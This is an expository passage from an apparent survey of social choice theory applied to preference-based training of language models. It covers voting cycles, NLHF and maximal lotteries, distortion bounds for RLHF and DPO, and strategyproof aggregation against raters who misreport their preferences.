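Cycles do occur in large populations, though. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one in a poll about who should be Denmark's prime minister. The poll compared candidates in pairs, as preference training compares responses.

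The electoral evidence may not carry over to language models. A country has a few parties, but a model can write a response for almost any combination of length, tone and content. If people disagree along several dimensions and every intermediate option is available, a Condorcet winner exists only under very restrictive conditions. Suppose three equally large groups read a 300-word news summary, and each wants as many words as possible on its own topic:

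| Summary | Words on politics | Words on sport | Words on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Y | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Z | 0 | 50 | 250 |

Politics and science readers prefer Y to X, sport and science readers prefer Z to Y, and politics and sport readers prefer X to Z. An equal split of 100 words per topic loses to X. Every division loses to some other division, because a writer can always take words from one topic and share them between the other two. A chatbot can let each reader choose a topic, but a company that writes one summary for everyone can't.

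### Cycles among raters

The most direct measurement comes from *TASTE*, in which Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied images rather than text. They asked two panels of five professional designers to compare graphic designs from four image-generation models. There were nine criteria in all, such as typography and color harmony, and each panel judged 80 prompts per criterion. Every designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and no individual designer's judgments in the released data were circular.

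If designers had ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would have had a majority cycle. The observed rate was at or below this on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, which individual variation obscures. If the designers had belonged to factions with incompatible tastes, cycles could have been more frequent than under random ranking.

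With only 80 prompts per criterion, though, chance could easily move a rate near 21% by nine percentage points. Five designers are also too few to show what designers in general prefer. In the earlier example, where 60% of people ranked three responses one way and 40% the opposite way, collecting one vote per pair produced a cycle 24% of the time, although the population had none. Regenwetter and colleagues (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, ask how often a sample's majority preferences match those of the population, using distributions based on real surveys. For a developer, this question is more useful than whether the sample contains a cycle, since a small panel can give the wrong ranking without producing one.

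Some apparent evidence of cycles in preference data comes from datasets that researchers built to contain them. To test models that can represent cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changes which quality decides each comparison. Response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar method. Researchers can use these datasets to test whether a model can learn a cycle, but not whether people's overall preferences contain one.

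A single AI judge can also produce cycles by contradicting itself. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had language models compare long answers to questions and checked whether each model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o did so in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These cycles differ from Condorcet cycles, in which every voter is consistent but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A developer who finds cycles in the labels from one AI judge needs a more reliable judge, since there are no conflicting preferences to combine.

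Nobody appears to have published an adequate count of cycles among people judging text responses, but some existing data could provide a start. The Google DeepMind dataset that Nasipuri and colleagues used has groups of five people who each ranked four statements, the same arrangement as in TASTE. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told raters to rank responses solely by their own preferences, values and interests. That avoids mixing personal preferences with guesses about company policy, but ten raters per prompt are still too few to distinguish a narrow majority from chance.

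A better dataset would have about 400 people from the relevant population rank the same six or so responses to each of several hundred prompts. With 400 raters, the margin of error on a pair is about five percentage points, so a 56% majority could be distinguished from a tie. The responses would need to differ in content and values, since rankings of near-identical responses would mostly reflect noise. Some raters would repeat the task later to test whether their rankings are stable. Researchers could then report how often any cycle occurs, how often there is no Condorcet winner, and how often each finding persists under resampling, with separate figures for ordinary requests and contested topics.

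### When a more detailed reward model exposes a cycle

The features a reward model uses determine which cycles it can register. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that each have or lack two features:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no |
| B | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes |

Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish A from C, so it has to give them equal scores and predict an even split between them. A model that uses both features can score all three responses separately, but it still can't match all three majorities. To predict a two-to-one majority, it has to score the preferred response log 2 higher than the other. A would have to score log 2 higher than B, B log 2 higher than C, and C log 2 higher than A. This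 is impossible because score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to 3 log 2.

Adding the second feature therefore doesn't reduce the loss. The best available model still predicts fifty-fifty on every pair, now because of the cycle rather than because it can't distinguish the responses.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest set of features can be worse than a smaller one, but this conclusion needs some care. A model given extra features could ignore them and keep its old scores, so exposing a cycle can't by itself raise the lowest loss that an unrestricted score could reach. When the loss in their experiments was lowest at an intermediate number of features, the way the scores were fitted must have contributed.

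The loss a cycle causes depends heavily on how lopsided its majorities are. A cycle of 67% majorities adds about 0.057 to the average loss per comparison, while a cycle of 51% majorities adds 0.0002. Dong and colleagues therefore count a cycle only if every majority in it exceeds a chosen margin, and for technical reasons their bound gives less weight to lopsided ones. Even without a cycle, a single score may fail to match the percentages. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, a score can rank the responses correctly, but a Bradley–Terry model that matched the first two figures would predict 69% for the last.

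### Choosing responses by lottery

Maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoid the contradiction by not using a score. A maximal lottery is a random choice of response that no other beats on average. It is the solution to a game in which two players each secretly choose a response, possibly at random. The player whose response the majority prefers wins the margin of that majority, and the other loses the same amount.

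Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a player chooses each one. Against an opponent who always chooses A, the player wins with C and loses with B, so c must be at least as large as b to avoid losing on average. Against B, a must be at least as large as c, and against C, b must be at least as large as a. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the player chooses each response with probability one third.

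When the margins are unequal, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which can give odd results. In the Oakland election, the lottery would choose Hutchinson 62% of the time, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%. Manigo lost to Resnick by 557 votes and beat Hutchinson by only 46, but is much more likely to be chosen than Resnick because Manigo is the only one who beats Hutchinson, the most likely choice.

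NLHF, which Google DeepMind introduced, applies the same idea to a language model. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Because it judges pairs, it can predict that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The developer then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest rival π′:

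maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the chance that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. In practice, KL penalties also keep both policies near the starting model. Halpern and colleagues note that without these penalties, the solution for one prompt and a finite list of responses is the maximal lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all its probability on that response, because any policy that sometimes gives another response would lose to one that always gives the winner. A 51% majority against each rival is enough. Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF can preserve minority preferences because a Condorcet winner is unlikely when a few random raters judge many responses. But if people's preferences about responses resemble those of voters, a winner will usually exist, and NLHF without penalties will give only the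 majority's response. Even without a winner, the lottery can exclude some responses. In one example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle, but the lottery gives one third to each of three and nothing to the fourth.

A single vote can also make a large difference. Suppose 301 people vote, A beats B and B beats C by 201 to 100, and C beats A by 151 to 150. The maximal lottery gives A and C just under 50% each. If one person switches from C to A, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's probability falls to zero. The KL penalties make this change less abrupt, but a developer who weakens them to get closer to the maximal lottery also makes the change more abrupt.

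It is unclear how much people gain from the lottery in a perfectly symmetric cycle. Suppose three equal groups value their best, middle and worst responses at 1, 0.5 and 0. A model that always gives A provides one group with 1, another with 0.5 and the third with 0, for an average of 0.5. The lottery gives every group an average of 0.5, which is fairer because no group always gets its worst response. NLHF also has a guarantee about average satisfaction, which is a reason to consider it even if cycles are rare.

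## How much average satisfaction is lost by learning from comparisons

NLHF's guarantee about average satisfaction addresses a problem that can arise even with only two responses, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a cake recipe. Response A ends with a warning about nuts, and response B ends with a serving suggestion. Eighteen of them cook for someone with an allergy, and their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 with A and 0 with B. For the other 82, it is 0 with A and 0.1 with B. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, B wins 82 to 18, even though average satisfaction is 0.18 with A and only 0.082 with B.

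The votes don't show how strongly people feel, and adding raters wouldn't help. Error rates do give some information about this, because someone who hardly cares which ending they get will often pick the wrong one, while someone who cares a lot rarely will.

### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far this information goes. In their model, each person has a satisfaction score u between 0 and 1 for every response to a prompt. The developer draws raters at random from the population and asks each of them to compare at least one pair. A rater picks A over B with probability

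1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to each person separately instead of to the whole population. Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, and is unrelated to the β that set the strength of the drift penalty in earlier formulas.

To find a plausible value, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person comparing the best possible response with the worst possible one picks the wrong one 1% of the time. The odds of a correct choice are then 99 to 1, so β is log 99, or about 4.6. Weaker preferences produce more mistakes:

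| Difference in satisfaction | Chance of picking the preferred response | Lead over 50%, in points | Lead per unit of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 11.3 | 113 |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 82 |
| 1 | 99% | 49 | 49 |

The logistic curve is steep near zero and flattens farther out, so a strong preference adds fewer votes per unit of satisfaction than a weak one. If the last column were constant, each person's contribution to the vote would be proportional to how much they cared, and the response with more votes would also have the higher average satisfaction. In the recipe example, the vote is much closer than 82 to 18, but B still wins with 50.4%.

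Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and the average satisfaction a method achieves. They give the method an unlimited number of comparisons. If training limits how far the policy may drift from the starting model, they compare the trained policy only with policies that obey the same limit, and they take the worst case over starting models as well.

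### The loss that no method can avoid

Some loss is unavoidable if each rater answers one question. Suppose the share of people who need the nut warning rises to 18.7%, which makes the vote between the two endings exactly even, and that there are 99 different serving suggestions, each worth 0.1 to the people who don't need the warning. Every comparison between two of the 100 responses then splits fifty-fifty, so the developer's data would look the same whichever response contained the warning. No method can do better than guessing, which gives less than half the average satisfaction that the warning would.

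With more responses and even fainter preferences among the majority, the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. This is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1, so it measures how much the curve bends.

NLHF never does worse than this. The proof needs only those two slopes. Write s for the slope at zero, which is β/4, and t for the average slope, which is the lead over 50% that a maximal preference earns. At β = 4.6, s is 1.15 and t is 0.49. A rater who prefers x to y by some amount picks x at most s times that amount more often than half the time. A rater who prefers y by some amount falls short of picking x half the time by at least t times that amount. Since s is larger than t and satisfaction is never negative, averaging over the population gives

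P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ s × U(x) − t × U(y)

where U is average satisfaction. The policy that NLHF finds wins at least half the time against every rival it is allowed to face, and one of these rivals is the policy with the highest average satisfaction. Putting NLHF's policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y makes the left-hand side zero or more. So s times NLHF's average satisfaction is at least t times the best achievable, and the ratio can't exceed s/t, or 2.34.

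The argument works for any starting model, any limit on drift and any way of choosing pairs that gives every pair some chance of being chosen. If people made no mistakes in their comparisons, the guarantees would be much weaker, because even the best randomized voting rules would then have a distortion that grows with the number of options, and a chatbot has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that satisfaction depends linearly on a response's features, which gives bounds that depend on the number of features instead.

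### How much worse RLHF can do

With no limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, which under ideal conditions is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at least about β when β is large, twice the unavoidable loss. At β = 4.6, their formula gives 3.1. Their bad case relies on nearly all comparisons involving one common response. A second response ties with it and a third narrowly beats it, so RLHF picks the third, although the second would satisfy people far more on average.

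They could prove only that the loss was at most about β²/4, or 5.5 at this β. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this bound to exactly twice the unavoidable loss, or 4.7, for voters who rank every option. Alipour and Goyal proved the same bound for the Copeland rule, which a developer in effect applies by training on majority labels, so this guarantee gives no reason to prefer either raw votes or majority labels over the other. Part of NLHF's advantage comes from choosing at random. They also show that any rule that picks a single winner from majority margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 for large β.

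The results for RLHF get much worse once training limits drift. A small example, adapted from the construction by Gölz and colleagues, again uses β = 4.6:

| Response | Value to 4% of people | Value to 96% of people | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

Suppose 99% of the responses in the comparison data are Z, so X and Y are almost always compared with Z. Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X only 4.4%, because the few people who love Y reliably choose it. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, although 69% of people would choose X over Y.

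This does no harm as long as the trained model can give Z, which has the highest score by far. But suppose the starting model hardly ever produces Z and splits its probability between X and Y. The limit on drift then prevents the trained model from switching to Z, so training can only shift probability between X and Y. It shifts it to Y, which provides about a fifth of the satisfaction that X would. As β grows, the curve becomes so flat that the 96%'s comparisons with Z barely show that they prefer X to Y. An ever smaller minority can then raise Y's score above X's, so the loss grows exponentially in β.

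Gölz and colleagues also consider the case where the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently, for example because certain responses tend to appear together. The link to the Borda rule requires every response to face the same mix of opponents, which no longer holds. They prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever the value of β.

| Method | Distortion for large β | At β = 4.6 |
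|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | at least about β/2 | at least 2.34 |
| NLHF, with or without a limit on drift | about β/2 | 2.34 |
| RLHF, no limit on drift | about β | between 3.1 and 4.7 |
| RLHF, with a limit on drift | at least exponential in β | at least 4.8 |
| RLHF, pairs not drawn independently | unlimited | unlimited |

The same concern applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs aren't independent draws either.

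Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid these losses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons in one step. It scores a response by dividing its new probability by its probability before DPO, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. With this score, DPO's loss function is the same one RLHF uses to fit a reward model, so both methods learn the same policy and have the same distortion. Neither method's scores match average satisfaction when people's preferences differ. Gölz and colleagues credit Ali Shirali and colleagues' work on direct alignment with heterogeneous preferences for showing that DPO also follows the Borda count.

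### What a ratio of 2.34 means for users

A distortion of 2.34 means that users' average satisfaction is at least 43% of what it would be under the best policy. Individual users can still get no satisfaction, as happens to the 18 people who needed the nut warning if the model gives the serving suggestion.

The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as zero satisfaction. In the recipe example, the 82 people got 0.1 from one ending and nothing from the other. Suppose we also count their satisfaction with the recipe itself, so that they value the response at 0.9 with the warning and 1 without it, while the other 18 still get nothing from a recipe without the warning. The differences in satisfaction, and therefore the votes, are unchanged. But average satisfaction is now 0.92 with the warning and 0.82 without it, and the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.12. People's choices depend only on differences,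 so the developer can't learn from any number of comparisons which description is right.

Ratios close to 2.34 therefore occur only where even the best policy satisfies people very little on average. The absolute loss is easier to interpret. With two responses and β at 4.6, following the majority loses at most about 0.2 points of average satisfaction on the 0-to-1 scale. The loss is that large when about 41% of people have the strongest possible preference for one response and the other 59% prefer its rival by a little over a third of the scale. A loss of 0.2 would be serious on a prompt about medication, but it is well under half of the scale.

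Learning from comparisons between two responses loses no average satisfaction if the people on each side feel equally strongly, because the larger side then has more satisfaction at stake. A loss requires a minority that cares much more than the majority. Nut allergies fit this pattern, and slurs, religious practice and advice about self-harm may too, but disagreements over response length usually don't. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 record how strong each rater's preference was, so someone could use them to count how often a few strong preferences lose to many slight ones.

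### How realistic the bad cases are

The exponential result for RLHF relies on comparisons almost entirely between responses that the starting model almost never gives. At β = 4.6, the published proof uses a starting model that produces responses like Z with a probability below one in 10^240. A less extreme model might also cause problems, but a developer who collects comparisons on the starting model's own responses can't face this situation, because Z would hardly ever appear in the data.

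In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), co-written with Haghtalab, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues confirm that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of RLHF that caps the reward scores. B is the largest gap between a response's log-probability in the comparison data and its log-probability under the starting model. In a representative case, the distortion grows in proportion to β times B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the data match the starting model, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible order of growth. In a summary for general readers, they describe the matched model as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". That claim is stronger than the theorem, since a constant times 4.6 could still be a considerable loss.

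A mismatch can easily arise in practice if a developer reuses comparisons of other companies' models. Prompting a model for diverse responses also creates a mismatch, because it moves the data away from what the model normally writes, but it has the benefit of making neglected viewpoints much more common in the data. If this makes a response five times as common, its gap is only log 5, or about 1.6, compared with more than 500 in the extreme construction.

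The guarantees for NLHF also assume conditions that no developer has. They apply to each prompt separately, with unlimited data, and don't cover generalization to new prompts. Gölz and colleagues give error terms for finite data, but with 1,000 equally common responses to one prompt, those terms become small only after well over a million comparisons on that prompt. Most prompts in the PRISM and HH datasets had a single rater. In practice, NLHF relies on a learned preference model, and errors in that model could easily outweigh the difference between 2.34 and 4.7.

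The calibration depends on why people make mistakes. Suppose 2% of raters toss a coin and everyone else always picks the response they prefer. People then misreport a maximal preference 1% of the time, as before, but they misreport a faint one at the same rate. Error rates therefore carry no information about the strength of a preference, and no method can guarantee a finite ratio. Mistakes improve the guarantee, however, if people make more of them the less they care. When people misreport a maximal preference 10% of the time and weaker ones more often, the best guarantee is 1.37.

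The retest of ChatGPT users described earlier gives a rough check. People repeated 74% of their strong preferences after three days and 59% of their slight ones, so errors were rarer for stronger preferences. A rater who picks the preferred response about 85% of the time would repeat an answer 74% of the time. If those strong preferences were the strongest possible, β would be about 1.7 and the best guarantee about 1.24. Most were probably weaker, and there were only ten participants, so the true β could be much higher.

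### Losses measured on real ratings

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of RLHF's distortion on real people's ratings of chatbot responses. The closest evidence for NLHF comes from a study of coffee ratings. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as satisfaction scores. They simulated one comparison per person, trained several methods on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied each method would leave them. In the main experiment, everyone always chose the coffee they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. In theory, NLHF's distortion has no upper limit under these conditions.

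The researchers compared each method with the best single mix of coffees for each of six overlapping groups, including the whole population. NLHF's distortion in its worst group averaged 1.28, so this group got about 78% of the satisfaction it could have had. Average distortion for the whole population can't have been higher than 1.28. When the researchers made people err as in the Bradley–Terry model, with β at 4, the worst-group figure was 1.27, compared with a theoretical limit of 2.07 for the whole population.

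The losses were much smaller than the worst case allows, but coffee may be an easy test. Even serving the four coffees at random had a worst-group distortion of only 1.12. Compared with random serving, NLHF raised satisfaction in the population as a whole but lowered it in several groups. The main comparison didn't include RLHF.

Brodkey and colleagues also had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" in the roles of sixteen kinds of people. NLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.36, compared with 1.74 for answers chosen at random. These simulated differences between people may not match real ones.

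Their own method uses what a chatbot already knows about its users, such as their settings or custom instructions, to give different groups different mixes of responses. It still needs only one comparison per person. The method lowered the worst-group distortion to 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for the sky question. It has the same worst-case guarantee as NLHF, but for every group at once. If the members of a group share a favorite response that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1 as more data is collected.

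Distortion measures only part of what users lose. Suppose half of all users value only the religious reply to a message about grief and the other half value only the secular one. Any single mix of the two gives an average satisfaction of 0.5, so even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 can't do better. A model that gives each user the reply they value achieves 1. On such prompts, a developer gains more from learning about the user than from any change to how it combines votes.

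### The case for studying worst cases

Defenders of this research can reply that ordinary data don't show how the methods differ. When most people agree, RLHF and NLHF choose the same response, so a test on everyday prompts would find no difference. Worst-case analysis showed that RLHF depends on which responses happen to be in the comparison data and that NLHF's guarantee doesn't. Gölz and colleagues regard high average satisfaction as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population, so it is reasonable to ask whether the standard method can fail to achieve it.

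This reply is persuasive, because researchers learned from the bad cases where to look, and Oko and colleagues then found a condition that developers can check. But the easiest remedy is to collect comparisons on the model's own responses, which doesn't require changing the voting rule. Once developers do that, the gap in average satisfaction between RLHF and NLHF is at most a constant factor in the worst case, and nobody has shown that users would notice it.

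Worst-case rankings of voting rules can also change completely with the assumptions. The older theory assumes that voters make no mistakes and that each voter's satisfaction scores add up to one. Under those assumptions, the best deterministic rule is plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, while the Borda and Copeland rules have unlimited distortion. Most voting theorists would put these rules in the opposite order. Alipour and Goyal show that the ranking reverses when voters make Bradley–Terry mistakes. Plurality's distortion can then grow with the number of candidates or exponentially in β, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland stays below a limit that depends only on β. The result is reassuring for the theory, but a developer who doesn't know how raters make mistakes should hesitate to choose a method based on these rankings.

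### Asking each rater for more

Developers can also reduce the loss by collecting better information. In the example with one nut warning and 99 serving suggestions, every pair splits evenly, so developers can't tell from single comparisons which response is the warning. Suppose each person compares the warning with one serving suggestion and then with another. The people who need the warning choose it nearly every time, and the rest choose it 39% of the time. If mistakes are independent, 31% of all raters pick the warning both times, but only 25% pick any given serving suggestion both times, so developers can identify the warning.

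Asking people to choose among three responses also works. If their choices follow the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, 38% pick the warning over two serving suggestions, while 33% pick a given serving suggestion over two other serving suggestions.

Acting on this information may mean giving up an axiom. If the share of people who need the warning falls from 18.7% to 18%, the warning narrowly loses to every serving suggestion. That makes it a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every head-to-head majority vote. Most theorists want a rule to avoid such options, but Gölz and colleagues prove that avoiding them rules out guaranteeing a distortion below 2.34 at this β, however many comparisons each rater makes. This result applies to both RLHF and NLHF. In the recipe example, the warning still provides more than twice the average satisfaction of any serving suggestion, so following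 the axiom makes users worse off on average.

Halpern and colleagues survey more general results. Two groups of researchers studied populations in which each person's satisfaction depends linearly on the features of a response. Both found that one comparison per rater can't always show which of two responses would be better for a developer who cares about equality as well as the average. With two comparisons per rater and some further mild conditions, the developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences. A third group found that, under separate conditions, asking raters to pick the best of three responses reveals essentially the same information. The time a rater takes to decide may also help, since it can indicate how strong the preference is.

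A developer who knows the distribution can choose a goal as well as pursue it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends average satisfaction as a goal because widely accepted axioms support it. Halpern and colleagues give an example where people may want a different goal. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who maximizes the product of people's satisfaction would choose the first response.

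Raters usually make many comparisons each, as they did for HH and PRISM, so instead of asking extra questions, a developer may only have to record which answers came from the same person. But those answers mostly concern different prompts, so using them requires assuming that a person's tastes carry over from one prompt to another, as the linear model does. The results also assume unlimited data, and estimating a whole distribution of preferences from a few thousand raters is much harder than estimating an average.

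A more basic difficulty is that these methods infer how much people care from how consistently they choose. A rater who always clicks on the longer response out of habit looks like someone with a strong preference for length. The theory also assumes that β is the same for everyone. If some raters are more careful than others, the methods will treat them as caring more and give their preferences more weight.

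## Whether strategic raters and duplicate responses change the result

If a developer infers how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose, a rater who knows this could gain influence by faking consistency. Someone with a slight preference for formal replies would only have to pick the formal one every time. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that almost any rule for choosing a winner sometimes rewards lying, but it doesn't identify who would lie. A manipulator has to care how the model turns out, have some idea of how the developer combines the judgments, and have enough influence to change the result.

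### Exaggeration under an average

Suppose a developer asks five raters how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Four of them want 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the fifth wants 5. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 4. If the fifth rater reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5, which is what that rater wants.

The others can do the same. If everyone keeps adjusting, the reports can settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The average is then back at 4 and nobody has gained anything, but five people with fairly similar views now appear to be split into two opposing groups.

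Using the median removes the incentive to lie. With honest answers the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the fifth rater reports 10. This rater can move it only by reporting less than 4, which moves it further from 5. Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging is only a partial remedy. The result is 4 when the fifth rater is honest and 4.33 when that rater reports 10, so lying still moves the result closer to 5.

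*Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) studies strategic reporting by people who each want an estimate to land near their own value. They can gain by misreporting their values when the estimate is the sample mean, but not when it is the median. For symmetric distributions, some other truthful estimators are more accurate than the median.

Exaggerating a score has little effect on the median, because the median does not depend on how far a score lies from the middle. For the same reason, sincere strong preferences also have little effect. In the recipe example, a developer who averages honest reports includes the nut warning, but one who uses the median leaves it out because the median person slightly prefers the serving suggestion.

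### The price of a strategyproof reward model

Responses differ in many ways at once, which gives raters more to lie about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods reward such lies, including methods designed for raters with different preferences. One of its examples has two unnamed features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about warmth.

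| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A developer who maximizes total satisfaction should choose A. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises rater 1's own satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off rater.

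Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single lying rater can eliminate nearly all the achievable satisfaction. In their construction, though, that rater claims a preference as strong as all the other raters' preferences combined. Giving every rater the same total weight would prevent this, but it would also ignore real differences in how much people care.

Removing every incentive to lie can also make the result much worse. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best policy in the worst case. Suppose ten raters each have a different favorite reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice gives a total of 9.9. But if a method favored it for being everyone's second choice, each rater would have a reason to rank it lower. With enough options, a strategyproof method can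 do little better than pick a random rater's favorite, for a total of about 1.

Their proposed method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this by also assuming that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The developer separately computes each rater's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make that rater's recorded choices most probable, along with a range of plausible error. The developer then takes the median across raters for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those ranges. The independence assumption fails for the ten raters, because giving one person's favorite reply means not giving anyone else's. It often fails for real responses too, since adding detail usually adds length.

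If the assumption holds, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons each rater makes. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a term for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the loss in average satisfaction is at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

A developer who doubles the number of raters therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in all, to keep the second term the same. PRISM's 18 comparisons per rater would be far too few to estimate hundreds of weights. The first term shrinks to zero only if the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows, which doesn't happen in cases like the nut warning.

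Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler strategyproof method, which answers each prompt as a randomly chosen person would. Lying can't help, because it only matters when the liar is chosen, and then it produces an answer the liar likes less. They show that a single model can usually reproduce the average effect of this lottery on everyone's satisfaction. In theory, the lottery can lose almost all the achievable satisfaction when a few people care intensely and most care slightly the other way. They tested it on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment). The lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable satisfaction, because that extreme pattern didn't arise. This result relies on preferences they estimated with a linear model.

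They also prove that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof method if raters never make mistakes and the training prompts match those the model later receives. The proof assumes that the model's choices follow the fitted probabilities. If a developer optimizes harder than that, raters again have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example of five people and three colors, red won 7 comparisons and blue won 6. If two of the three people who like blue best falsely chose green over red, red would drop to 5 and blue would win.

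### Why paid raters seldom have a motive

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* states that "annotators are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are many options and the result is a score. They suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems than strategic raters.

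The number of options is probably the weaker part of their argument. A rater can't predict which of a million responses a lie will affect, but doesn't need to. Someone who always marks down warm replies trains the reward model to penalize warmth, even in responses nobody has judged.

A better reason not to worry is that raters lack a motive to rate strategically. A paid rater usually works for a supplier, sees a few responses at a time, and may never use the finished model. The average rater in Anthropic's HH dataset contributed less than 1% of the comparisons. Developers may also drop raters who disagree with them too often, as OpenAI did when it hired for InstructGPT. A rater who wants to keep the job therefore has more reason to guess what the company wants than to work against it.

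That is still a false report, but a median wouldn't prevent it, because the rater is trying to affect their pay, not the model. A median also wouldn't make a bored rater read the responses. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) tries to cover more of these motives. It models crowd workers who want influence or payment, and looks for a way to weight their feedback so that honesty earns them more of either in the long run.

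Raters can also get around strategyproofness with fake accounts. In the bluntness example, the rater who wants 5 could open two more accounts and report 5 from each. The seven reports would then be 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, with a median of 5. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this because every ballot states its owner's true preference. Conitzer and colleagues list resistance to multiple accounts as a separate property, called false-name-proofness.

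### Feedback buttons and public consultations

Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button have more reason to care about the model than paid raters do. One person among millions has almost no influence on common prompts, but a small group can more easily sway the feedback on rare topics. If questions about a small company's product attract 50 clicks a month, 30 employees could change what the model learns about it.

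*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter feedback from unvetted users. The developer shows them responses from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's. This should catch people who click at random. It would be less effective against someone who answers honestly about recipes but lies about one political party, since that person would look like a reliable rater.

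Participants in public consultations know what they are deciding, which gives them a motive to answer strategically and a clear outcome to aim for. An advocacy group could tell its members how to rank the options. Recruiting a random sample, rather than inviting anyone to take part, makes this harder under any voting rule. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often people answer strategically in consultations about AI or through feedback buttons.

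### Votes and submissions on Chatbot Arena

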